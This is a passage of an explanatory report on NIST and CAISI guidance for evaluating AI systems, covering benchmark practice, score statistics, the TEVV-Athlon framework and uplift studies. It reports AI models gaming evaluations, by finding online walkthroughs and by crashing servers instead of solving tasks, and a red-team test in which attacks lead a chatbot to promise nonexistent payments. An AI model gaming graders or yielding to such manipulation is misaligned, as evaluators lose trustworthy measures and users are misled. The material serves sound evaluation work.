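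The next two practices mostly require discipline. Staff write code that sends each file to each model, then run it and track the results. If they run every file five times on both models, they will have 3,000 summaries. At ten minutes each, a person would need 500 hours to mark them, so the office has a third model mark them using the lists of facts. The international guide recommends checking automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample. If caseworkers mark 150 summaries and often disagree with the model, the office should fix the automatic marking before it looks at the scores.

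A careful tester is likely to find the most surprises during debugging (practice 2.4). The code might cut off every file at page 40, so both models miss everything after it. The marking model might reject "1,200 dollars" because the expected answer is "$1,200". In both cases the score would look normal, and only someone reading the summaries would notice the problem.

There is good evidence that checking raw test data by hand is worth the trouble. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers towards particular neighbourhoods by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) explains that manual checks of the raw data were essential because they revealed invented content and faults in the prompt template that the automatic scoring had missed.

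A model can also earn points in ways the tester did not intend. CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating in its own evaluation logs. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, as when models found online walkthroughs for hacking challenges. In "grader gaming", the model exploits a gap in the marking, as when some models crashed servers with generic attacks instead of exploiting the weakness the task targeted. A summariser with no internet access has few chances for solution contamination, but it could exploit the marking unintentionally by repeating nearly the whole file, so the one-page limit belongs in the protocol.

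Reading every transcript is impractical when agents work for hours, so CAISI has built tools that use AI to search for such faults. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* calls for shared practices and tools so that other evaluators can do the same. For the benefits office, having experienced caseworkers read a few dozen summaries would be a reasonable start.

### Analysis and reporting

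Suppose on the first run through the 300 files, one model includes every listed fact in 270 summaries (90%) and the other in 276 (92%). CAISI recommends that evaluators report a confidence interval or standard error with each score. The 95% margin of error for each score is about plus or minus three points, so a two-point gap is a weak reason to prefer the second model. If the second model costs twice as much, the office should probably buy the first.

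The draft identifies two sources of this uncertainty. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce a good summary on one run and a bad one on the next. The result also depends on which 300 files the office picked. Running each file five times reduces the first kind of uncertainty, but reducing the second requires more files. Neither calculation covers the effect of a different prompt, and the draft cautions in practice 3.1 that such factors may lie outside the statistical analysis. NIST published a separate report, NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results.

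Under Practice 3.2, evaluators should share how they ran the test and what the results were, and consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The office can publish its prompt, settings and scores, and another agency could learn a lot from them, but it cannot simply publish 3,000 summaries of people's medical histories, even without names. Those files make the test realistic, and the office has to protect them, so the draft's advice on openness works best for public benchmarks.

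The last practice is to report qualified claims. The office could report that 92% of the model's summaries of 300 closed disability claims included every fact on the caseworkers' lists, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, and state the prompt and model version. It should not say that "the model summarises benefit claims with 92% accuracy", which claims more than the test showed. The office should add that it did not test claims in other languages, or whether caseworkers who read the summaries decided claims correctly. It should report the rate of invented facts separately.

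The draft's practices produce a sound number and a fair description of it, but the office's manager will still want to know whether 92% is good enough. That depends on how accurate caseworkers' own notes are. The model looks useful if those notes miss a listed fact in 15% of files, but not if they miss one in 2%. The international guide recommends baselines of this kind, and collecting one might be the most valuable addition the office could make, though it would take many hours of caseworkers' time.

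### How well the draft fits the plan's request

The AI Action Plan asked for help with agencies' own evaluations, both for their "distinct missions and operations" and for compliance with existing law. CAISI says the draft is mainly for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including developers, companies or agencies that deploy it, and outside evaluators. This includes federal agencies that use AI, but the draft is not specifically for them. The announcement mentions neither the plan nor federal agencies, although it says better evaluations can inform procurement and invites comments from procurement specialists.

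A general method is a reasonable way to accommodate agencies' different missions. CAISI does not know which facts matter in a disability claim, and a guide covering every agency's work would be enormous and soon out of date. The worked example suggests that the method carries over well to an agency's own task, but the agency has to supply the weights for different errors, the test files, the lists of facts and the standard for success. An agency with data scientists and patient caseworkers could do this, but one with neither would know what was needed and be unable to produce it, unless NIST also provided the "resources" that the plan mentions alongside guidelines, such as worked examples or ready-made tests for common government tasks.

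The draft is less useful for legal compliance. If the model omitted facts more often from the files of claimants with foreign names, its overall score could still be 92%. The office could follow all nine practices without noticing the problem, because its objective didn't include checking for it. This was the main complaint of the civil rights groups that commented on the draft.

### What commenters wanted changed

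CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the public record consists mainly of those that commenters posted themselves. Advocacy groups and academics have more reason to post theirs than AI companies do, so the published comments may not represent the whole set. Three commenters with quite different interests all welcomed the draft and objected mostly to what CAISI had left out.

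NFHA and 17 other organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology, focused on the first two practices. NFHA found in its housing test that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure and why. An evaluator who doesn't plan to measure discrimination at that point can do everything else well and still miss it.

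The coalition therefore wants practice 1.1 to cover two legal ideas. *Disparate treatment* means that a system gives different outputs for identical inputs when the people belong to different protected groups, such as races or religions. The benefits office could test for it by changing only the claimant's name in a file and comparing the summaries. *Disparate impact* concerns unequal outcomes. The office could test for it by using unaltered files to compare how often the model omits facts from men's and women's claims. For practice 1.2, the coalition wants evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect these differences.

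Its other requests go further. It asks for legal and compliance staff to help set objectives, and for human review, red-teaming and field tests alongside benchmarks. It also asks for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, and for NIST to put resources into public benchmarks for these fields. When a test reveals harm, it wants NIST to recommend what the organisation should do. Several requests use the word "require", which does not suit a voluntary guide. NIST could recommend these steps, but another body would have to make them compulsory.

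Civil rights statutes are existing law, so a guide to testing for compliance with them is well within what the AI Action Plan requested. But the plan also directs NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a task NIST listed in its March 2026 briefing. Staff could reasonably wonder how a chapter on discrimination would be received. Practice 1.1 could instead include a sentence telling evaluators to consider the anti-discrimination law that applies to them. That would be less than the coalition requested, but easier to defend.

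The Princeton researchers had a different concern. They argued that the draft pays too much attention to whether a model *can* do a task and too little to whether it does so dependably. Their evidence came from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 study by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and four colleagues. The team tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and repeated each task five times. It also reworded instructions without changing their meaning, altered the format of data and simulated technical faults such as timeouts. From the results it calculated 12 measures in four groups:

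- **Consistency:** whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes when the wording, data or equipment changes.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** whether it breaks set rules, and how much harm results when it does.

Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability, which combined the first three groups, improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when a request was phrased differently. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. In simulated customer service, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The researchers found these violations, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed, by having a language model check the full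 transcripts against a list of rules.

The benefits office example shows why consistency matters. Suppose two models each produce a complete summary 90% of the time over five runs. The first always fails on the same 30 files, all of which contain handwritten letters, so the office can give those files to a person and use the model for the rest. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any file in any run. It would succeed in all five runs on only about 59% of files (0.9⁵), and the office could not tell which summaries to distrust. Both models would get roughly the same score in a single run.

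The researchers want reliability added to the objectives in practice 1.1 and to the protocol principles in 2.1, with repeated runs as a basic requirement. In the current draft, evaluators choose the number of runs by weighing cost against uncertainty. The researchers also want evaluators to report how results vary for each task and to state whether an agent will assist a person or act alone, since 90% accuracy may be fine for an agent that assists but unacceptable for one that acts alone.

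The researchers call their findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. The newest models they tested were about a year old by December 2026, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. They also found that faulty answer keys distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy, which makes debugging more important when measuring reliability. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong, and predictability scores improved for almost every agent once the team used only verified tasks. The argument for repeated runs does not depend on the trend continuing, because one run cannot separate the two models in the benefits office, however good models become. Cost is a better objection, since five runs of a summariser are cheap but five runs of an agent that works all day on each task may not be.

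The Box Commons, a group that promotes independent credentials for AI agents, noted that the draft treats evaluation as a one-time task, with no advice on how often to repeat it or what should trigger a new test. If the vendor updates the claims model in June, a score from January describes a product that the office no longer uses. NFHA found a related problem with the model that does the marking. Its developer can withdraw it, which breaks the whole test. The Box Commons, which has a clear interest in certification, also wanted advice for people who use results to certify or insure AI systems, and for readers who do not know what a confidence interval is. The last point applies equally to the manager of a benefits office.

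The reasons CAISI gave for the draft's narrow scope when releasing it are the best available reply to these comments. CAISI said that automated benchmarks are common and may be especially useful to organisations that lack time, expertise or money. It acknowledged that they cannot meet every objective and said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. This answers the requests for field tests, red-teaming and human review, which need their own methods. It is less convincing on reliability, because the Princeton team measured that with automated benchmarks, and the draft already notes that many of its practices apply to properties such as robustness. It also does not answer the coalition's request about objectives, because deciding whether to look for discrimination is part of practice 1.1, whatever type of test follows.

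### Still a draft

CAISI does not appear to have finished the guide. In early December 2026, eight months after comments closed, NIST's list of CAISI news had no final version of NIST AI 800-2, though it included two later reports in the same series and several evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI would probably have announced a final version, since it announced the draft and the later reports. The newest item on the list is the draft on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

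The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has already based much of its July 2026 guide on the initial draft and refers readers to it for detail. A federal agency can use the draft in the same way, since adoption would be voluntary in any case. Writing the draft into a contract would be riskier, because CAISI could still add, drop or reword practices, and a vendor and an agency might then disagree about which version applied.

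## The statistics of a benchmark score

CAISI's draft guide to benchmark testing recommends that evaluators report how much a score could vary by chance. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, explains how to calculate this variation. CAISI and ITL released the report as a finished publication in February 2026, while the guide was still a draft. The report fits the AI Action Plan's second action, on measurement science, better than the first, though NIST also recommends it to people who buy AI systems.

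### Two meanings of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators use one percentage to answer two different questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system performs on the exact questions in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would perform on all the similar questions the test could have included. Statisticians call that larger set a superpopulation.

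The benefits agency from earlier sections wrote 200 questions for its chatbot, but the public will ask thousands of others, so the agency needs to know the chatbot's generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the test covers everything that matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public.

The average score is the usual estimate of both accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and generalized accuracy, but the two estimates have different margins of error. Both are uncertain because the chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next. The estimate of generalized accuracy is also uncertain because it depends on which questions happened to be chosen.

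### A worked example

Suppose the staff ask Chatbot X each of their 200 questions five times, which gives 1,000 answers. They don't know that X has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the set and a 45% chance in the other half, so its true average is 70%.

The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lands from the true value by chance. To calculate it, we need two variances. The variance within questions, W, measures how inconsistent X is when it answers the same question repeatedly. For a question with success rate p it equals p(1 − p), so the average is:

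W = (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2 = 0.1475

The variance between questions, B, measures how much the success rate differs from one question to another. Here every question is 25 percentage points from the average:

B = 0.25² = 0.0625

With n questions and K tries at each, the standard errors are:

Benchmark accuracy: √(W / (n × K)) = √(0.1475 / 1,000) = 1.2 points

Generalized accuracy: √((B + W/K) / n) = √((0.0625 + 0.0295) / 200) = 2.1 points

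*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula for generalized accuracy. The formula for benchmark accuracy leaves out B because the questions are fixed rather than sampled at random.

A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. That would be correct for generalized accuracy if the staff had written 1,000 questions and asked each once. But five answers to the same question share its difficulty, so the fifth adds less information than an answer to a new question would. When questions differ in difficulty, treating the answers as independent overstates the standard error of benchmark accuracy and understates that of generalized accuracy.

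The staff can only estimate these quantities. For generalized accuracy, they average the five tries at each question, find the standard deviation of the 200 averages, and divide it by √200. For benchmark accuracy, they need the variation among tries at the same question. They could instead compare the total scores from five runs of the whole test, but this wastes information. In a simulated test of 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on individual questions.

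The agency can also use the formulas to decide how to spend its money. With one try per question, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 3.2 points. Five tries would reduce it to 2.1, but no number of tries could get it below 1.8 with only 200 questions. Miller advises evaluators to stop adding tries once W/K is much smaller than B.

Miller advises evaluators against removing the inconsistency by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, because this can change the score itself. If the agency's questions were all true-or-false and X answered each in a single word, then at temperature zero X would always give its more likely answer. It would get the first half right and the second half wrong on every run, for a consistent score of 50%.

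### Comparing two chatbots

Suppose a rival, Chatbot Y, has success rates of 97% and 53% on the same two halves, for an average of 75%. The table shows 95% margins of error, which are 1.96 times the standard error, for a case where both averages the staff observe equal the true averages.

| Calculation | Margin on X's 70% | Margin on Y's 5-point lead | Is the lead clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.4 | ±3.3 | Yes |
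| Generalized accuracy, ignoring that both answered the same questions | ±4.2 | ±5.7 | No |
| Generalized accuracy, comparing them question by question | ±4.2 | ±3.3 | Yes |
| Treating all 1,000 tries as independent | ±2.8 | ±3.9 | Yes, but with the wrong margin |

If the agency had only each chatbot's score and standard error, it could not rule out that Y's lead came from the choice of questions. A question-by-question comparison removes most of that doubt. Both chatbots struggle with the same half of the test, so a harder set of questions would lower both scores and barely change the gap. The formula for this *paired* comparison replaces B with D, the variance of the gap between the two success rates:

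√((D + Wₓ/K + Wᵧ/K) / n) = √((0.0009 + 0.0295 + 0.0278) / 200) = 1.7 points

D is tiny here because Y leads by two points on the easy half and eight on the hard half, so the gap stays close to its five-point average. If the questions one chatbot found hard were unrelated to those the other found hard, pairing would leave the margin at ±5.7.

Wang found that real models mostly resemble the first case, because models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, a typical unpaired comparison can detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing the answers and averaging over many tries lowers that minimum to two to four points.

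Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. Under plausible assumptions, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap between two chatbots needs about 969 independent questions, even if each chatbot's score on a given question never varies between tries. The agency's 200 questions are enough to identify a clearly better chatbot but will often fail to separate two close ones.

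### The mixed model

The formulas above handle each chatbot's results separately and do not estimate which questions are hard. The main proposal in NIST AI 800-3 is a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM, which describes many AI models' answers to many questions at once. NIST notes that GLMMs are established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. A simple one, in standard notation, has three lines:

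yᵢₘₖ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢₘ)

log(pᵢₘ / (1 − pᵢₘ)) = aₘ − dᵢ + cᵢₘ

dᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²) and cᵢₘ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Term by term:

- **yᵢₘₖ** is the result of AI model m's k-th try at question i, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. "Bernoulli" means a weighted coin toss that gives 1 with probability pᵢₘ.
- **log(pᵢₘ / (1 − pᵢₘ))** is the log-odds of success. It is 0 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.94 at 95%. This scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding and subtracting terms can never produce a success rate above 100%.
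- **aₘ** is the AI model's ability. Statisticians call it a fixed effect because each AI model has its own separate value.
- **dᵢ** is the question's difficulty. It is a random effect, which means that evaluators treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with variance σ². This is how the equation represents the superpopulation.
- **cᵢₘ** allows for a question that one AI model finds unusually hard or easy given its ability.

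"Mixed" refers to this combination of fixed and random effects. On the log-odds scale, Chatbot X has an ability of about 1.37, and the agency's questions have difficulties of −1.57 and +1.57. A chatbot with an ability 0.5 higher would score about two percentage points higher on the easy questions and 12 points higher on the hard ones. Unlike raw percentages, the scale accounts for how little room a model already at 95% has to improve.

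To get generalized accuracy, evaluators calculate the chance of success at every level of difficulty and average the results over the bell curve. Using only a question of average difficulty would overstate X's accuracy. X would answer such a question correctly about 80% of the time, but its overall accuracy is 70%, because its chance of success falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

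Software fits the equation by finding the abilities and variances that best explain the observed answers. It also estimates each question's difficulty from how all the AI models did on it. If there are few answers to a question, the software moves the estimate towards the average, so that a couple of unlucky answers don't make the question look extremely hard.

The same fit also breaks down the variance. The equation above is equivalent to adding a random nudge to the log-odds on each try, with the model succeeding if the sum is above zero. These nudges follow a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is always π²/3, or about 3.29. The variance between the agency's questions is 1.57², or about 2.47. Differences between questions therefore account for 43% of the total variance for X, and inconsistency between tries accounts for the rest. On the percentage scale, the questions' share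 is B / (B + W), or 30%, so a report should specify its scale.

### What NIST found

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on real results. In a simulation, researchers know the true accuracy, so they can check whether a method recovers it. The GLMM estimated generalized accuracy correctly and with less uncertainty than the "regression-free" method, which averages question scores as in the worked example. NIST adds that the GLMM must be well specified, meaning that its assumptions suit the data.

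The team tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores for each model but quite different confidence intervals, the ranges formed by a score and its margin of error. For generalized accuracy, the intervals were widest with a simple average and the usual standard error, narrower with the regression-free method, and narrowest with the GLMM. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than necessary. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as X and Y do without a paired comparison. A ranking on GPQA-Diamond can therefore be correct for those exact questions but weak evidence of which model is better at science.

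Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. Question writers had labeled the questions at three levels, from "undergrad - hard" to "expert", but the typical estimated difficulty for the models was about the same at each level. NIST suggests that people and language models may struggle with different things, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, a buyer can't assume that a chatbot that can answer "expert" questions will also manage those labeled as easier.

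The breakdown of variance revealed a difference between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of the models averaged roughly 83%: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models' success varied more from one question to the next on the table problems than on the logic task, but less when they repeated the same question. If the agency's chatbot behaved as the models did on the table problems, staff could find the topics it gets wrong and send questions about them to a person. If it behaved as they did on the logic task, its mistakes would be harder to predict, and asking each question several times would do more to improve the estimate of its accuracy.

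### If the assumptions are wrong

The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including that question difficulties follow a bell curve. That is false in the worked example, where every question is either easy or hard. In *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011) reviewed the effects of assuming the wrong shape and concluded that they are usually slight, especially for comparisons within groups of related observations. In data on 2,763 women with heart disease, they tried four very different shapes and got nearly the same estimates of what affected high blood pressure.

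On a benchmark, all the answers to one question form a group, so comparisons between AI models that answered the same questions should be fairly safe. Estimates of overall accuracy are less safe because they depend directly on the spread of question difficulties. The two-value pattern in the worked example is among the worst cases. In simulations that McCulloch and Neuhaus cite, there was a moderate loss of precision when the true distribution had only two values, but little or none when it was skewed or had two humps.

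A more serious error is to use an equation that assumes the random effects are equally spread in every group when their spreads differ greatly. The review warns that this can cause substantial bias, and it could well happen on a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties of "undergrad - hard" questions were more spread out than those of "expert" questions. An evaluator comparing the two groups should allow each its own variance.

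NIST says GLMMs provide some ways to check their assumptions, and that a failed check can reveal a problem with the benchmark. NIST also says no single formula suits every evaluation, and it asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. The averages in the worked example are probably enough for the benefits agency. A GLMM is more useful for a laboratory that tests many models and also wants to learn about the questions.

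### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. If the staff wrote ten questions about each of 20 benefit rules, a chatbot that misunderstood one rule could fail all ten questions about it. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the variance by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. With ten questions per rule and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the standard error for X's generalized accuracy rises from 2.1 to about 3.0 points.

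The adjustment can be far larger. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used a maths benchmark that generates many versions of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, the software test that OpenAI abandoned. Forty of its tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

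Clustering can also distort comparisons between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subject categories. For the median pair, clustering by subject nearly doubled the number of questions a tester would need to separate the two models. For one pair, it multiplied the number by 31.5 because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects. Miller recommends standard errors that account for clusters whenever questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, these standard errors were about three times as large as the ordinary ones.

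### Small tests

The standard formulas also fail when a test has few questions. If a chatbot answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the calculated margin of error is zero, even though the chatbot could still get similar questions wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations and found that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a simple Bayesian calculation, which combines the results with a stated starting assumption. For 20 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

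Tests of AI agents are often small because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that fits Bayesian relatives of NIST's mixed model. The software estimates related tasks together, so results on one reasoning test inform the estimate for another. According to the paper, this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The method requires more work and judgement, since evaluators must choose their starting assumptions and check that the software has found a stable answer.

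*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a simpler Bayesian procedure. Evaluators keep sampling answers until each model's interval is narrow enough, and claim a difference only if the intervals do not overlap. This rule is easy to explain but can miss a real difference. In the worked example, X's and Y's intervals for generalized accuracy overlap, although the paired comparison shows that Y is better.

### Item response theory and its critics

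NIST's GLMM is closely related to *item response theory*, or IRT, which exam boards use to estimate test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a common version that gives each question a second property called discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If the strongest models do no better on a question than the weakest, its discrimination is close to zero, and the recorded answer may be wrong. CAISI uses an approach inspired by IRT to combine scores from several benchmarks into one capability level.

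Researchers disagree about whether one ability scale suits language models. *JE-IRT* (2025) analysed 112 models on ten benchmarks and found many questions that weaker models answered correctly and stronger ones did not. *Zipbench* (2026) found that a single ordering of questions from easy to hard was consistent with the results of 20 models on each of four benchmarks. These findings can be reconciled because *Zipbench* plots success rates over neighbouring questions, which smooths out the exceptions that *JE-IRT* counts one by one. One scale may therefore describe total scores well but predict individual answers badly. BenchMIRT, a more flexible tool from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once from the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks.

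Another weakness of the difficulty estimates is that their precision depends mainly on the number of different test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or hundreds of models give much less precise estimates than the large groups of people who take human exams, and NIST's estimates come from 22 models. Its finding about chemistry is fairly reliable because it averages over many questions, but its estimate for any single question is better treated as a reason to reread the question than as proof of a fault.

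### What more questions cannot fix

Agents add another source of error, the scaffold around the model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, added scaffold terms to a mixed-effects model and applied it to 22 agent benchmarks. They measured how dependably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most about 0.10. Removing the rest of the error would require testing with more scaffolds. Agencies usually buy complete systems, so these results are fairly good news for them, as long as they test the version they intend to buy.

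No statistical method can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If ten of the agency's 200 recorded answers are wrong, a perfect chatbot will score 95%, and more tries will only make that wrong figure more precise. If X saw the questions during training, its benchmark accuracy still describes how well it does on them, but its generalized accuracy could be far lower, and the margin of error would not reflect this. Nor would it reflect a problem with construct validity. The staff may have written all 200 questions in the language of the agency's handbook, while the public asks about a missed payment in half a sentence, with the name of the benefit wrong. The margin of ±4.2 points applies only to questions like the ones the staff wrote. To learn how X handles the public's questions, the staff would have to collect some and test X on them.

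## Guides for custom tests, human uplift studies and monitoring in use

Three NIST documents from 2026 cover matters that benchmark scores leave out. The TEVV-Athlon framework, still a draft, is a method for designing a custom assessment from several kinds of test. A second draft covers uplift studies. NIST AI 800-4, which is final, surveys the problems of monitoring AI systems in use but does not offer solutions.

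*Reality Check* (2025), a position paper, explains why such work is needed. Ordinary capability tests can measure an AI system's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive, but not its second-order effects, which are the longer-term results of people using the system. For example, a list of 200 questions could catch a wrong answer from the benefits agency's chatbot, which is a first-order effect. It would not reveal a second-order effect, such as some people missing payments because they trusted the chatbot and stopped calling the helpline.

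### The TEVV-Athlon framework

TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's umbrella term for checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its use. In ordinary engineering usage, verification would establish that a benefits chatbot replies within five seconds, as its contract requires, while validation would establish that a chatbot built to that contract helps people claim benefits.

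NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for a TEVV methodology. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft of one, NIST AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 6 October. The framework is meant to work for almost any AI system, from simple statistical models to agents. NIST asked commenters about basic matters, including its definitions of the four words in TEVV, so even the vocabulary could change. (NIST is also outlining a TEVV "zero draft", an early text that it hopes standards bodies will take up.)

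An organisation that follows the framework produces its own "TEVV-Athlon", a set of tests chosen for one purpose. It has three kinds of component. *Events* and *tools* produce data on *blocks*, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a short summary from the university UMBC, describes blocks as "targeted measurement domains". For a chatbot, accuracy could be a block, a trial in a local office could be an event, and the observers' report form could be a tool.

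*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages of the work: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. The benefits agency could go through them as follows before launching a public website chatbot that answers questions and cites the agency's handbook.

In the first stage, managers write down the decision they face (whether to launch, restrict or delay the chatbot) and the harm they most want to avoid. In this case, the harm is that someone who qualifies for a payment gets a wrong answer and never applies.

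In the second stage, staff turn those concerns into blocks and choose events and tools that will produce data on each.

| Block | Event | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A test of 200 written questions | An answer key that caseworkers have checked |
| Use of sources | The same test | Software that compares each answer with the passage it cites |
| Resistance to manipulation | A two-day red-team test with 40 planned attacks | A list of things the chatbot must never say |
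| Usefulness to the public | A trial with 60 visitors to one office | A short interview after each visitor has used the chatbot |

The third stage is to run the tests. Suppose the chatbot answers 182 of the 200 questions correctly (91%), but in 24 cases the cited passage does not fully support the answer. Three of the 40 attacks get it to promise a payment that does not exist. After using it, 39 of the 60 visitors (65%) can correctly say whether they should apply.

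The fourth stage is to interpret these results together. To explain the gap between 91% and 65%, staff read the visitors' conversations. They find that many visitors forgot to mention a partner's income and that the chatbot answered without asking. An average of the four scores would have hidden this problem. The agency decides to delay the launch until the chatbot asks follow-up questions, and to repeat the office trial afterwards. It also records that it has not tested the chatbot in Spanish or with software for blind users.

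A basic version of the tool in the second row of the table already exists. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026) presents the source-checking tool mentioned earlier, a set of open-source probes that isolate each claim in an AI-written report and use a language model to judge it against the cited source, following a strict marking guide. The probes check for invented claims and for exaggeration, such as "suggests" becoming "proves". If the handbook says that *most* applicants with a partner must report joint income, and the chatbot tells everyone with a partner to do so, the probes should flag the error.

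NIST demonstrated the probes on a report that an openly available model wrote from a computer science textbook. Using a fixed set of documents simplified the test because the model could not make search errors. A benefits handbook is also a fixed document, so the method should suit the agency fairly well. The probes can also give the AI feedback so that it corrects its answer before anyone reads it. An agency that used them this way would need a different check for its assessment, because the chatbot would already have revised its answers until they passed the probes.

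This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, reports that NIST discusses the law in the draft and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests. He praises NIST for not listing tests that every system must pass. In his experience, organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He would ask evaluators what they were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test.

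Because of this flexibility, however, two agencies that buy the same chatbot could choose different blocks and events and get results that can't be compared. A vendor could also build a TEVV-Athlon out of tests it expects to pass. Marks's questions would help a careful buyer notice this, but would not produce comparable numbers. A shared collection of events and tools for common government tasks would help more, and NIST asked commenters to suggest examples and supporting materials.

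The framework suits the AI Action Plan's request better than the benchmark guide does in one respect, because a TEVV-Athlon starts from whatever the organisation wants to know, including whether a system complies with the law. The civil rights groups that criticised the benchmark guide could make equal treatment a block, with an event in which staff change only the applicant's name. But agencies don't have to include that block, and NIST's announcement addresses organisations in general without mentioning federal agencies.

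### Measuring uplift

In the example, 65% of visitors reached the right conclusion after using the chatbot. To tell whether the chatbot helps, the agency needs the comparison group that an uplift study provides. The chatbot is a large improvement if only 40% of visitors reach the right conclusion after reading the agency's ordinary website, but it makes things worse if 70% do.

CAISI's draft on the subject is NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" means AI. CAISI published it on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so it is not yet settled guidance. The SP 2400 prefix probably also reflects the change in terminology. NIST (2026) used it the same month for a new edition of its guide to attacks on AI systems, previously published as NIST AI 100-2.

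The method comes from medicine and the social sciences, and some choices arise in every uplift study, whatever the final guidance recommends. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model helps novices carry out cyberattacks. The tester recruits 100 volunteers with basic computer skills and gives each one day to break into a practice server. A computer randomly assigns 50 to work with the model and 50 to work without it. Random assignment matters because if volunteers chose for themselves, the two groups would differ in other ways. For example, those who picked the model might already be more skilled or more confident.

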